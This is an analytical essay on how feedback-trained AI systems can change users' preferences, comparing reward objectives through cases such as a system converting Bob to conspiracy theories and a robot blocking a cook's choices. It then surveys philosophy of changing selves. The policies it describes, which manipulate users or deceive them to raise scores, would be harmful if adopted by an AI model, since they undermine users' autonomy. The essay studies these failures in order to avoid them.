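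Lock-in can also happen to people who start with harmless preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a scenario in the video game *Overcooked*, where a human and a robot cook soup together. Each completed dish takes three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. In their version, the human also gets a point for each delivery of the kind she enjoys. This can add 1 point per dish if she enjoys only plate deliveries, or 3 if she enjoys only onion deliveries. Her taste for onions, θ, ranges from 0 to 1. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate she delivers moves it halfway to 0.

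Suppose she starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. Under real-time reward, the robot has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and delivers onions. Her θ rises to 0.5 after one onion, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and she can then earn more points for the same soup. Under initial reward, the robot instead has a reason to get in her way if she reaches for an onion, even though delivering it would help the team. One onion would halve her preference for plates, and the original scores don't count what she would enjoy afterwards. In both cases, the robot shapes her tastes by restricting what she can try.

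Optimising initial reward can also lead a system to push a person *away* from the cognitive state whose scores it is using. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he lives as a poet he will dislike it. By his initial scores, the assistant should get him to become a poet and then keep encouraging him for as long as it runs, even though he will no longer be in the cognitive state that wanted this. By his scores at the time, each step as a poet is worth −10, so the total keeps falling the longer he remains one.

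The assistant isn't obviously wrong to help Derek start. He knew poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, as people do when they take up hard vocations. The more serious objection is that the assistant never stops helping, because the total it maximises depends only on what Derek thought at the beginning, however miserable he later becomes. Carroll and colleagues point out that we can construct examples like this in which the person's real-time reward is as low as we like. Relearning the reward would help here, unlike in Bob's case, because an unhappy Derek would say he wanted to give up poetry.

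They also give a less plausible example with more complete numbers. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants two, so he scores his situation −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His AI system can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three, and then he will drink two. His original scores rate this outcome 0, up from −1, because he now drinks the two units he originally wanted. His new scores rate it −5, because he is anxious and still falls short of his target. The system therefore makes him anxious if it optimises initial reward, and leaves him alone if it optimises real-time reward.

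The best policies for Bob and Derek show how far the objectives diverge, assuming a horizon of ten steps:

| Objective | Bob, starting natural | Bob, starting influenced | Derek, starting ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Influence | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | Influence | Influence | Encourage until the last step, then stop |
| Initial reward | Do nothing | Influence | Encourage throughout |

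The strangest entry is Derek's under final reward. It probably arises because stopping at the last step lets the ambitious Derek return in time to give the scores. He then approves of all the years he spent as a poet, even though he hated them at the time. Under privileged reward, the entries depend on which Bob or Derek the developers have chosen.

Carroll and colleagues would leave Bob alone when he is in his natural state and would not push Derek into poetry, though they present these as their own moral judgments, which others may reject. On those judgments, optimising real-time reward gives the right answer for Derek and the wrong one for Bob. Optimising initial reward does the reverse, provided Bob starts in his natural state.

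### The case for summing each moment's reward

Real-time reward has the most direct defence of the four. Each moment of a person's life belongs to whoever they are at that moment, so their score at that moment should decide how good it is. Someone who accepts this can also accept converting Bob. He scores one step at −100 and the other nine at 100, so he is better off if those numbers are right. On this view, we are reluctant to convert him only because we don't believe the numbers.

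The defence assumes that the value of a life, or of a conversation, is the sum of the values of its moments. Philosophers have long disputed this. Carroll and colleagues cite James Griffin, who criticised the "totting-up" model of well-being in 1986, and other writers who hold that the story of a life matters in its own right. A career that rises from misery to success can have the same total as one that falls from success to misery, but few people would be indifferent between them. The objection applies equally to real-time, final, initial and privileged reward, since all four are sums, and Carroll and colleagues accept additivity for the sake of their comparison.

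Real-time reward also requires scores from different cognitive states to be on the same scale. The total of 800 is meaningful only if natural Bob's −100 is exactly as bad as influenced Bob's 100 is good. The comparisons behind most RLHF can't establish this. The Bradley-Terry model fits only the difference between two options' scores, so if each comparison is between two options for the same Bob at the same moment, adding a constant to all of one Bob's scores changes none of the predictions. Adding 200 to natural Bob's scores, for example, makes inaction worth 210 to him and influence 100. His choices stay the same, but under real-time reward, never influencing him now earns 2,100 over ten steps and always influencing him earns 1,000, so the best policy reverses. It also reverses under final reward. Under initial reward, the constant adds 2,000 to every policy's total, so the ranking doesn't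 change.

Ratings on a fixed scale give an absolute level as well as a difference, but a 5 from someone a chatbot has just soothed may not mean as much as a 5 from the same person when she is alert and sceptical. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether we can compare satisfaction between people, and Carroll and colleagues note that comparing one person's selves at different times is also contested.

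Even if all the scores were on one scale, real-time reward could favour a policy that the person rejects in every cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues construct an abstract case, which we can illustrate with compliments. In her ordinary mood, a user scores a plain reply 5 and a reply with a compliment 0, because she finds compliments irritating. But a compliment puts her in a cheerful mood for the next reply, when she scores a plain reply 25 and a complimentary one 20. She prefers plain replies by 5 points in either mood, so there is no normative ambiguity.

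If she starts in her ordinary mood and gets ten plain replies, her real-time scores total 50. The policy that maximises this total compliments her in the first nine replies and not in the last. It earns 0 for the first reply, 20 for each of the next eight and 25 for the tenth, a total of 185. But if she scored all ten replies in the same mood, she would score them lower than ten plain ones, whichever mood it was. The totals would be 5 against 50 in her ordinary mood and 205 against 250 in her cheerful mood.

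Carroll and colleagues prefer to respect the person's autonomy when all her reward functions agree. This fits what a reward model learns, which is how people evaluate a system's behaviour. Someone in a good mood can give higher scores to behaviour she wishes would stop. A defender could reply that she is better off cheerful, whatever she thinks of compliments, and that position is coherent if the scores measure happiness. But to maximise her happiness, developers would have to measure it instead of her evaluations.

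Another defence of the result for Bob is that he has simply understated his objection. If becoming a conspiracy theorist for the rest of his life would really be so terrible, then natural Bob should score the step that converts him far below −100, and his score should fall further as the horizon grows. We can work out how low it would have to be. If he gives that step a score of $x$, influencing him throughout earns $x + 100(H-1)$ and never influencing him earns $10H$, so inaction is better only if

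$$x < 100 - 90H.$$

Over ten steps he would need to score his conversion below −800, and over a hundred steps below −8,900.

Carroll and colleagues compare this to *strategic voting*, in which people misreport their preferences to get the result they want. Suppose natural Bob lowers his score to −900 to protect himself over ten steps. Influenced Bob can respond by raising his own score for influence from 100 to 112. Over his nine steps that adds up to 1,008, so the total for influence is 108, which again beats the 100 for inaction. Natural Bob then has to lower his score further, and the two can keep responding to each other without end. If both may exaggerate, we can no longer use their scores to judge how much either of them cares.

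Natural Bob's original scores already express his objection to losing his judgment for many steps. He gives −100 to every step on which the system influences him, which comes to −1,000 over ten steps. Real-time reward counts only the first of those scores, because after that step the system has changed him into someone who approves. The defender may object that Bob could include the later steps in his first score without exaggerating, since losing his judgment for nine further steps may seem worse to him than losing it for one. But to fit his full objection into that score, he would have to know the horizon and foresee how his later self would vote, and annotators comparing two replies know neither.

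## How the description of a case changes the verdict

Diana is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, in which case she is energised by the next step, or do nothing, in which case she is tired by the next step. Carroll and colleagues gave her the same scores as Bob, whose AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist:

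| In Bob's case | In Diana's case | Score for inaction | Score for influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | Energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

When Diana is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her, including at times when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then. Many people who would leave Bob alone would let the trainer nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues use the two cases to argue that the formal model alone may not be enough to work out what a system should do.

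### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Bob's case and Diana's case are formally identical.
2. A rule that depends only on formal structure recommends the same behaviour in formally identical cases.
3. The right behaviour differs. The system should leave Bob alone, and the trainer should nudge Diana.
4. Therefore no such rule is right in both cases.

The two cases are formally identical. If we replace "natural" with "tired", "influenced" with "energised" and "show conspiracy theories" with "nudge", every transition and every score stays the same.

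The second premise applies to the objectives in the previous section. Over ten steps, real-time and final reward favour influence in both cases, and initial reward favours inaction in both if Bob starts natural and Diana starts tired. Comparing each policy with inaction doesn't separate the cases either, because inaction has the same effects and scores in both. A developer could separate them by deciding to use natural Bob's scores and energised Diana's, but would need to know what the names mean, and the structure doesn't include that information.

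Carroll and colleagues call this *unidentifiability*, which means that the available information fits more than one answer. The losing chess player was an earlier example, since we couldn't tell from his moves alone whether he wanted to win. In Diana's case, we know everything she wants in both cognitive states but still can't identify the right action.

### Testing the premises

An obvious objection to the first premise is that the model leaves out the facts that separate the cases. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, exercise is mostly healthy, and Diana presumably chose to have a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but reply that in practice developers would find it very hard to include everything relevant, especially if people have to express it through their scores.

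Adding facts to the description may not be enough either. Suppose we add an entry to the world state that is 1 if the system's message is false and 0 if it is true. The two cases now differ, but a rule based only on the structure gives no basis for treating 1 as worse than 0 unless somebody's scores depend on that entry. Influenced Bob's scores don't, because he believes the theories. Natural Bob's might, but using his scores to decide which value is worse means we have already decided to trust natural Bob.

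The third premise is the least secure. As Carroll and colleagues point out, nudging Diana may be paternalistic, since she may be right not to want the bother. They assume only for the sake of argument that nudging is correct. When they assess the policies, they rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. The pair proves nothing to anyone who would leave both Diana and Bob alone, because a single rule can then get both cases right.

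However, the argument needs only one pair of cases with the same structure and different verdicts, and we can pair Bob's case with a clearer one. Suppose a car's AI assistant sounds an alarm when the driver, alone on an empty road, starts to nod off. While drowsy, he scores the alarm −100 and silence 10. Once awake, he scores the alarm 100 and silence −100, and without the alarm he would drift off again. Hardly anyone would want the assistant to follow the drowsy driver's scores.

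We can also remove the paternalism by starting Diana in her energised state. She then asks for the nudges and never objects to them while they continue. If Bob starts out influenced, he likewise asks for the theories and never objects while they continue, yet many people would want the system to stop showing them to him. Someone who thinks a system should always defer to what a person wants now would silence the alarm and keep supplying Bob with theories. The argument gives that person no reason to change their mind, because the verdicts about the cases are among its premises.

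One could also object that the scores are wrong. Losing touch with reality is worse than getting an unwelcome message from a trainer, so natural Bob should object to influence far more than tired Diana does. If natural Bob gave a score of −900 and tired Diana gave −100, then over ten steps real-time reward would again favour leaving Bob alone but would still favour nudging Diana. These are the verdicts the argument assumes.

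This works only if each person's scores in different cognitive states are on the same scale, which the comparisons behind most reward models can't establish. Without a common scale, the cases are even harder to tell apart. With only two actions and one state of the outside world, natural Bob's two scores show only which action he prefers. We can rescale his 10 and −900 to 10 and −100 without changing how he ranks any two policies. Any other case with the same transitions then has the same structure as Bob's, provided the person rejects the influence beforehand and approves of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such matches could occur even if we knew the true reward function for each cognitive state.

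If the scores are comparable, their sizes could distinguish the cases. But someone would have to show that Bob's aversion is nine times as strong as Diana's without choosing that ratio to get the verdict they wanted.

Carroll and colleagues base their claim on intuitions about cases and don't test whether people's verdicts change with the story. An experiment could give several groups the same transitions and scores but tell each group a different story, then ask what the system should do. If the answers differed, we would still need to find out whether people were using relevant facts from the story or reacting to its wording.

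### Was it a change of preference at all?

Most people would say the driver wanted to stay alive all along and was just sleepy. If his preferences never changed, there seems to be only one reward function to serve, and perhaps the same is true of Diana and Bob.

Carroll and colleagues are reluctant to call hunger or tiredness a change of reward, just as they are with changes in belief. Someone who refuses a second breakfast right after the first hasn't obviously changed her preferences. But even if developers could separate such factors from the rest of the reward, they would still have to decide how the system should treat them. Diana's tiredness may distort her judgment, as the driver's sleepiness does, or it may be a good reason to rest, and the trainer can't tell which just by classing it as a passing condition.

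Two economists, Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, went much further. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining apparent changes of taste by changes in prices and incomes. One of their examples is a person who enjoys good music more the more of it he hears. His utility, the measure of how well he satisfies his tastes, is a fixed function $U(M, Z)$, where $M$ is the music appreciation he obtains and $Z$ is everything else he consumes. He produces appreciation from listening time $t$ and a stock of skill $S$, which Stigler and Becker call *consumption capital*. Leaving out the effect of education, at age $j$:

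$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots)$$

Past listening increases $S$, so each unit of music appreciation takes the listener less time than it used to, and he consumes more of it although $U$ hasn't changed. With heroin, past euphoria reduces the stock, so the user needs more of the drug for the same euphoria. If he is unwilling to give up much euphoria as it comes to require more heroin, he takes more of the drug while getting less euphoria.

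We can describe Diana in the same way. She always likes being fit, but a workout takes more effort when she is tired. Bob's case is closest to Stigler and Becker's account of advertising, which they think changes consumers' knowledge, "whether real or fancied", but not their tastes. On this description, Bob always wanted to understand the world, and the system convinced him that conspiracy theories would help.

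Bob now has a single fixed taste, but we still have to decide whether his reward depends on how much he understands or on how much he thinks he understands. The first option favours natural Bob's verdict and the second favours influenced Bob's. The second is enough for Stigler and Becker, because they want to explain what people buy, and people can be led to buy a product by a false belief about it as well as by a true one.

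Their one conclusion about welfare is that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the harm and took the drug anyway has higher utility than he would if somebody had prevented him. They call an addiction "harmful" if consumption reduces the stock, which doesn't imply that taking the drug is unwise. The conclusion requires that the user foresaw the consequences and chose them, so it doesn't extend to Bob if the system converts him without his foreseeing or choosing it.

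Economists more commonly explain changes of preference as learning. On this view, which Dietrich and List (2009) describe as standard in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, people's fundamental preferences stay fixed, and new information changes which options they expect to satisfy them. This fits the man who stopped approving of a herbal remedy when he learned that it interfered with his heart medicine. Developers still have to choose whether to score the system by his actual beliefs or by correct ones, because a system that scores well when its user *believes* things are going well can raise its score by deceiving him.

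Learning also can't explain every case. Dietrich and List (2012) point out in *Where do preferences come from?* that someone who learns by the rules of probability keeps ruling possibilities out, so many of the resulting preference changes would be irreversible. But Bob and Diana change back after a single step without influence. A person whose preferences changed only through learning would also have no reason to guard against his own later choices, yet a man fighting alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside.

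Dietrich and List instead explain such changes by what a person pays attention to. Each option has properties, and at any moment only some of them matter to the person. Call this set $M$ (no longer music appreciation). A stable *weighing relation*, written $\geq$, ranks combinations of properties. The person prefers option $x$ to option $y$, or is indifferent between them, exactly when

$$\{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \ \geq\ \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

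In their example, someone choosing a cake ranks healthy above sweet, and either property above neither. When only sweetness matters to her, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. When only health matters, or when both do, she prefers the healthy one. A change in which properties matter to her can therefore change her preferences without changing her weighing relation.

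Suppose Diana cares only about rest when she is tired and only about health when she is energised. Being left alone is restful, and a nudge is good for her health. The model then explains why she changes her mind. Knowing how she weighs health against rest might settle the matter, but her preferences reveal this only if she sometimes cares about both at once. If she never does, her preferences in each state would be the same whether the weighing relation ranked health above rest or rest above health.

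Even if Diana sometimes considers both rest and health, we still have to decide that her preference at those times should guide the trainer. Dietrich and List leave room to ask whether a person weighs properties in an acceptable way, and which properties she ought to attend to in a given situation. The question about tired and energised Diana then becomes whether rest or health should count when she is on the couch.

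They also offer a version in which Diana's preferences are stable but her perception of the options changes. She always prefers encouragement to nagging, but she might perceive the nudge as nagging when she is tired and as encouragement when she is energised. We would then have to decide which perception the trainer should go by.

### Making the cognitive state part of the world

Another way to describe the case is to grant that Diana's evaluations change but treat her cognitive state as part of the world. The state becomes the pair $(s_t, \theta_t)$, and one fixed function gives a reward for each step from one pair to the next. Somebody still has to choose whose scores go into that function.

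The first nudge, for example, starts with tired Diana, who scores it −100, and ends with energised Diana, who scores it 100. If we use the score of the person at the start of each step, we get real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that this ignores $\theta_{t+1}$ for no stated reason. We could also use tired Diana's scores at every step, whatever state she is in. Both reward functions are fixed, but over ten steps the first favours nudging at every step and the second favours doing nothing.

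Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any objective if its state includes the whole history. Let $\xi$ be the complete record of a run, including every world state, cognitive state and action, and let $U(\xi)$ be any objective that gives each record a number. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is $U(\xi)$, so the best policies are the same as in the original DR-MDP. Some objectives don't need the whole history. For real-time reward, the current cognitive state is enough.

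Suppose Diana starts tired and the trainer acts twice. The construction gives an ordinary decision process for each objective, with the same histories, actions and transitions every time. Only the reward at the last step differs:

| Objective | Reward after two nudges | Reward after doing nothing twice | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 0 | 20 | Do nothing |
| Final reward | 200 | 20 | Nudge twice |
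| Initial reward | −200 | 20 | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward, using energised Diana | 200 | −200 | Nudge twice |

This weakens the idea that a person's "true" reward function, one that accounts for all their changes, would resolve the problem. We can write down such a function for every objective in the table, so writing one down doesn't show that it represents what Diana really wants.

The same freedom limits the unidentifiability argument. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that starts at random in either Bob's case or Diana's, and claim that any choice of $U$ must lead it to act wrongly in one of them. This is too strong if the record shows which case the system is in, because $U$ could then use natural Bob's scores in his case and energised Diana's in hers. The claim holds for objectives that treat matching structures alike. Carroll and colleagues say that special-purpose objectives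 are easy to pick for examples this simple.

Developers can do this for Bob and Diana because there are only two cases and the developers have already judged both. Whatever a social media feed shows its users influences them, perhaps towards a hobby, a holiday destination or a political party. Nobody can decide in advance, for every user, which of these changes the system should encourage, avoid or ignore. The developers have to choose a general objective and hope that it gives acceptable results in cases they never considered.

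## Whose judgment decides whether a change was for the better

Philosophers have studied a related problem in people who make a choice knowing that it will change what they value. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had predicted, and was happy. He had become someone he previously didn't want to be, but he had chosen well by the standards he now held.

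Ullmann-Margalit calls a decision *big* when it transforms the person who makes it, they can't undo it, they know both of these things at the time, and the option they rejected stays on their mind. In the usual theory of rational choice, we judge a decision by the chooser's beliefs and desires. A big decision leaves two sets of these, one from before and one from after. Each set can be consistent and still conflict with the other, so we can't apply the theory until we choose between them.

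The philosopher L. A. Paul adds that a person may not know enough beforehand to judge an experience that will transform her. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul's definitions. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience, and *personally* transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. Having a child may be both. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, argue that when the experience is part of what she has to evaluate, she can't predict its value on good evidence. If the experience also changes her core preferences, she will judge it afterwards by a different standard.

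### The earlier self

One answer is to go by the values people have when they decide. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this the *present-aim theory*. In its simplest version, people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. Parfit defends the theory against the view that we should do whatever makes our whole lives go best, giving equal weight to every part of our future.

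Parfit takes an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but he expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If his life goes best when it fulfils the desires he has throughout it, he has to give those future values as much weight as his present ones. He might have to avoid signing a petition because it could embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks giving the later values equal weight is clearly irrational if the young man now considers them worthless. He compares values with beliefs. People can say that something is true even though they once didn't believe it or may one day stop believing it, but they can't honestly say that it is true and that they don't believe it now.

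The young man might expect to grow wiser. Parfit replies that if he can predict a particular change of mind, and thinks the later view better justified, he has in effect changed his mind already. This reply applies only to changes he can predict in detail. A woman who expects motherhood to teach her something, without knowing what, can't adopt the lesson in advance.

Under the present-aim theory, people should act on the values they hold at the time, so the young man should follow his middle-aged values once he has them. Parfit gives a case in which he most wanted to be a poet when he was young, and later lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry. He says most of us would find it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write poems. A system that keeps optimising someone's initial reward therefore gives priority to the earlier self's values for longer than Parfit's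 theory would.

Parfit's example of the Nineteenth Century Russian gives the earlier self a stronger claim. A young socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and asks her to promise not to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard him as only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

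Normally, someone to whom we made a promise can release us from it. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. We make exceptions when something clouds a person's judgment, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked us to withhold, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife can still believe she isn't released, because she made her promise to the young man she loved and married, a different self who no longer exists to release her.

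Parfit presents this as a sincere and plausible way for her to see her husband. He admits there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that Parfit makes the case look simpler than it is, and that people could find his view of persons much harder to live by than he admits.

The example is also persuasive largely because the young man is generous. Suppose he had been a cynic, and had made his wife promise to evict the peasants whatever he said later. If he asked her twenty years later to let them stay, few people would want her to keep her promise. If we explain this by saying that a promise to do something cruel never binds anyone, we are judging the two selves by their ideals, and it no longer matters which came first.

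### The later self

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defer to the later judgment in their work on *nudges*. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without removing any of the options. For example, a cafeteria might list its healthy dishes first because people tend to pick what they see first. Thaler and Sunstein accept such a nudge if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves".

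Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, spells out this test. A nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards under ideal conditions, with as much time as they needed, all the relevant evidence, unlimited ability to assess it, and no irrational influences such as temptation. The test is hypothetical, so nobody has to actually ask the person.

*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) connects the test with the liberal political tradition. The test gives the final say to the people who made the choice, who may be in a unique position to know whether it made them better off. After a transformative choice, the later self also has experience that the earlier self lacked. The father in Ullmann-Margalit's story knows what it is like to have a child, which his younger self could only guess at from watching his friends.

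The test is easiest to apply when people already had a clear preference and the nudge helped them act on it. *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates these cases from those in which the nudge itself produces the preference. For example, a patient whose doctor can present an operation in two ways may end up content with either decision. Sunstein adds, in a passage Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, that a nudge can also change a preference someone already had, and that person may then be grateful for a nudge they didn't want. Paul and Sunstein conclude that the test is indeterminate for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They suggest that comparing people's welfare could settle such cases, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether the outcomes can be compared.

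Pettigrew thinks the test can also give a definite but wrong answer. He imagines that he is childless and prefers to stay that way, but expects that he would come to prefer being a parent if he adopted. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad of it afterwards, so the nudge would pass the test. Yet the government would have steered him towards something he didn't want, knowing that adopting would make him want it.

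The philosopher Elizabeth Harman found the same flaw in people's reasoning about their own choices. Pettigrew adapts one of her examples to show that "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason to do something, though it may seem a good reason to go for a run on a cold evening. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. But if she conceives now, she will be glad she didn't wait, because she will love that particular child and won't wish she had had a different one. Her future gladness is still a poor reason to conceive now.

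Successful manipulation passes the test in the same way. Suppose a religious sect recruits a woman, and she comes to value obedience above her career and her old friends. Under the ideal conditions she has all the evidence, so if her new commitment depends on the recruiters' lies, she will find out. But if the recruiters changed what she cares about, she may thank them even if she knows exactly how they did it.

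Pettigrew suggests asking people both whether they are glad of the choice they made and whether they are glad somebody nudged them towards it. The second question protects people who would rather make their own mistakes, but only if they still feel that way afterwards, which the recruit does not.

### Agreement before and after

One natural fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the change. Before adopting, Pettigrew would object to the nudge, and so would Deborah before conceiving. The recruit would have objected to the sect, and natural Bob objects to the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues examine a similar formal rule for AI systems, which requires all of a person's selves to agree.

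Pettigrew shows that agreement isn't enough by comparing two versions of the adoption case. In the first, which he calls Happy Parent, he comes to love a life he didn't want. In the second, Unhappy Parent, he slightly prefers becoming a parent and would go on preferring it, but parenthood would make him value his life much less. His numbers show how much he values each life as a whole:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
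|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Happy Parent, after not adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent, after not adopting | 120 | 128 |

In all three rows for Unhappy Parent, he ranks parenthood above staying child-free, so he would approve of a nudge towards adoption both before and after it. But Pettigrew thinks he should stay child-free. He would then have a life he values at 120, though he would mildly regret not adopting, whereas adopting would give him a life he values at only 12. His approval reflects only which life he thinks is better, and not how much less he would value either life after adopting.

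Someone could object that Pettigrew should not overrule a preference that never changes. His case resembles that of the user who finds compliments irritating in every mood but scores everything higher when she is cheerful. In that case, Carroll and colleagues sided with her constant preference. Pettigrew instead gives weight to how much each self values the life it is living, and he can do so only if the 120 and the 12 are on the same scale.

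Requiring agreement also gives the earlier self a veto, however bad its reasons. A father who thinks his daughters shouldn't go to school would refuse any influence that might change his mind. The rule would then forbid that influence, even though he might be ashamed of his refusal if his mind did change.

When change is gradual, it may be unclear when to ask for the person's approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses love as an example. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee with them doesn't transform anyone, but love can transform a person little by little. If we ask for approval before each small step, the person may agree every time and still end up changed in a way they would have refused at the start. If we ask only once, beforehand, they have to judge a whole relationship that hasn't happened yet.

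### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew keeps the requirement of agreement but changes what each self should consult. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, published in 2019, treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves who may value different things. Whoever is deciding now acts on behalf of them all, much as a government acts for citizens who disagree. He calls the value that one self gives to a life its *local utility*. The deciding self should combine these into a *global utility*:

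$$G(o) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(o)$$

Here $o$ is a possible life, $u_i(o)$ is the local utility that self $i$ would give it while living it, and $w_i$ is the weight that the deciding self gives to self $i$, with all the weights adding up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the deciding self multiplies each global utility by its present estimate of the probability of that life and adds the results. A nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after the nudge.

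Suppose Pettigrew gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self. The life of a parent then has these global utilities before he decides:

$$\text{Happy Parent: } \tfrac{3}{4}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 128 = 38 \qquad \text{Unhappy Parent: } \tfrac{3}{4}\times 128 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 12 = 99$$

Staying child-free doesn't change his values, so it scores 12 in Happy Parent and 120 in Unhappy Parent, whatever the weights. He should therefore adopt in Happy Parent and stay child-free in Unhappy Parent. The first verdict holds as long as his future self has more than about 3.3% of the weight, and the second as long as his future self has more than about 7%.

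Pettigrew introduced Happy Parent as an example of an illegitimate nudge, so it is surprising that the nudge passes his own test. It passes because adopting has the higher global utility beforehand and will have an even larger advantage afterwards. He explains that the original objection considered only what his present self wants, when that self was supposed to be deciding for his other selves too. Readers who still object to the nudge can treat the case as evidence against his test.

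The result also depends on measuring the earlier and later selves' utilities on a common scale. If we divide both numbers for the happy parent's later self by 16, he still prefers parenthood by the same ratio, 8 to 0.25. But the global utility of parenthood before the decision is then 8, less than the 12 for staying child-free, so he should stay child-free.

Paul's more basic objection is that we can never adequately predict how a new kind of experience would change what we value. In Pettigrew's example, he has talked to enough parents to expect that his preferences would probably reverse. Their testimony is reasonable evidence for his purpose, since he wants to know how he would value parenthood once it had changed him. But it is weaker evidence of how strongly he would value it, which he also needs for his calculation.

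Even a person who knew the utilities of all their selves would still have to choose how much weight to give each one. Pettigrew thinks we are obliged to give at least some weight to every self, unless we find its values morally abhorrent. He thinks we may owe more weight to a past self who made sacrifices for us, or to a future self whom the decision will especially affect. Beyond these obligations, he allows people to favour the selves they identify with or to spread the weights as evenly as they can.

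Susanne Burri doubts that this gives people enough guidance. Her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) discusses his example of Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He now wants to do this, but knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Suppose each self values its preferred use at 10 and the other at 4. The self with more than half the weight then decides the choice. Pettigrew would give more weight to the present self, because Fernando shares more memories and values with it, so the money would go to charity.

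Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her retired self, because that self's values are morally better. Pettigrew's formula also allows that choice, since it strictly requires only that the weights add up to 1. It can therefore represent almost any decision after we have made it, much as an ordinary decision process can represent any objective. Burri still recommends the book, because she believes no work in decision theory can do much better.

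Bob's case can also depend on the weights. Natural Bob values ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000, and influenced Bob values them at 1,000. If the system leaves Bob alone, he values his ten steps at 100. If natural Bob gives himself three quarters of the weight, conversion has a global utility of −500 and he should refuse it. If he instead gives equal weight to himself at each step, conversion has a global utility of 800, because he is natural at only one of the ten, and he should accept it. After conversion he would accept it under either weighting. Natural Bob can prevent this result by declaring the conspiracy theorist's values abhorrent and giving him no weight, but then the decision rests on his moral judgment and the weighted sum adds nothing to it.

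Different selves will also set different weights, so the question of whose judgment decides seems to return. The parent will give the parental self more weight than the childless man did. Pettigrew replies that someone choosing on behalf of other people must consider their interests but doesn't have to weigh those interests as they would. He thinks the same applies between one person's selves. The self that is deciding still gains an advantage by setting the weights, and asking for approval at both times limits that advantage.

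Anyone who wants to nudge another person has to discover that person's weights, and Pettigrew thinks people's testimony and past choices can provide evidence of them. But people often have never set any. Suppose Pettigrew has no settled weights, but would choose ones that favour staying child-free if he thought about it. He thinks it would be wrong for the government to nudge him towards adoption, even if he would endorse the result on reflection, because a powerful institution would be shaping its citizens' goals, as it does when it puts party propaganda in schools. This objection concerns who is doing the influencing, and it would stand even if all his later selves approved.

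### An idealised self

A person's earlier and later selves can both be ignorant or confused, so many philosophers appeal to a better-informed judge. One version of Parfit's present-aim theory replaces people's actual desires with the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. Thaler and Sunstein's test similarly idealises the later self.

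Roderick Firth goes further in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), because his judge doesn't have to be the person concerned. He analyses moral claims in terms of how any *ideal observer* would react. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no particular interests or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. This observer wouldn't favour a person's earlier or later self merely because it came first or last.

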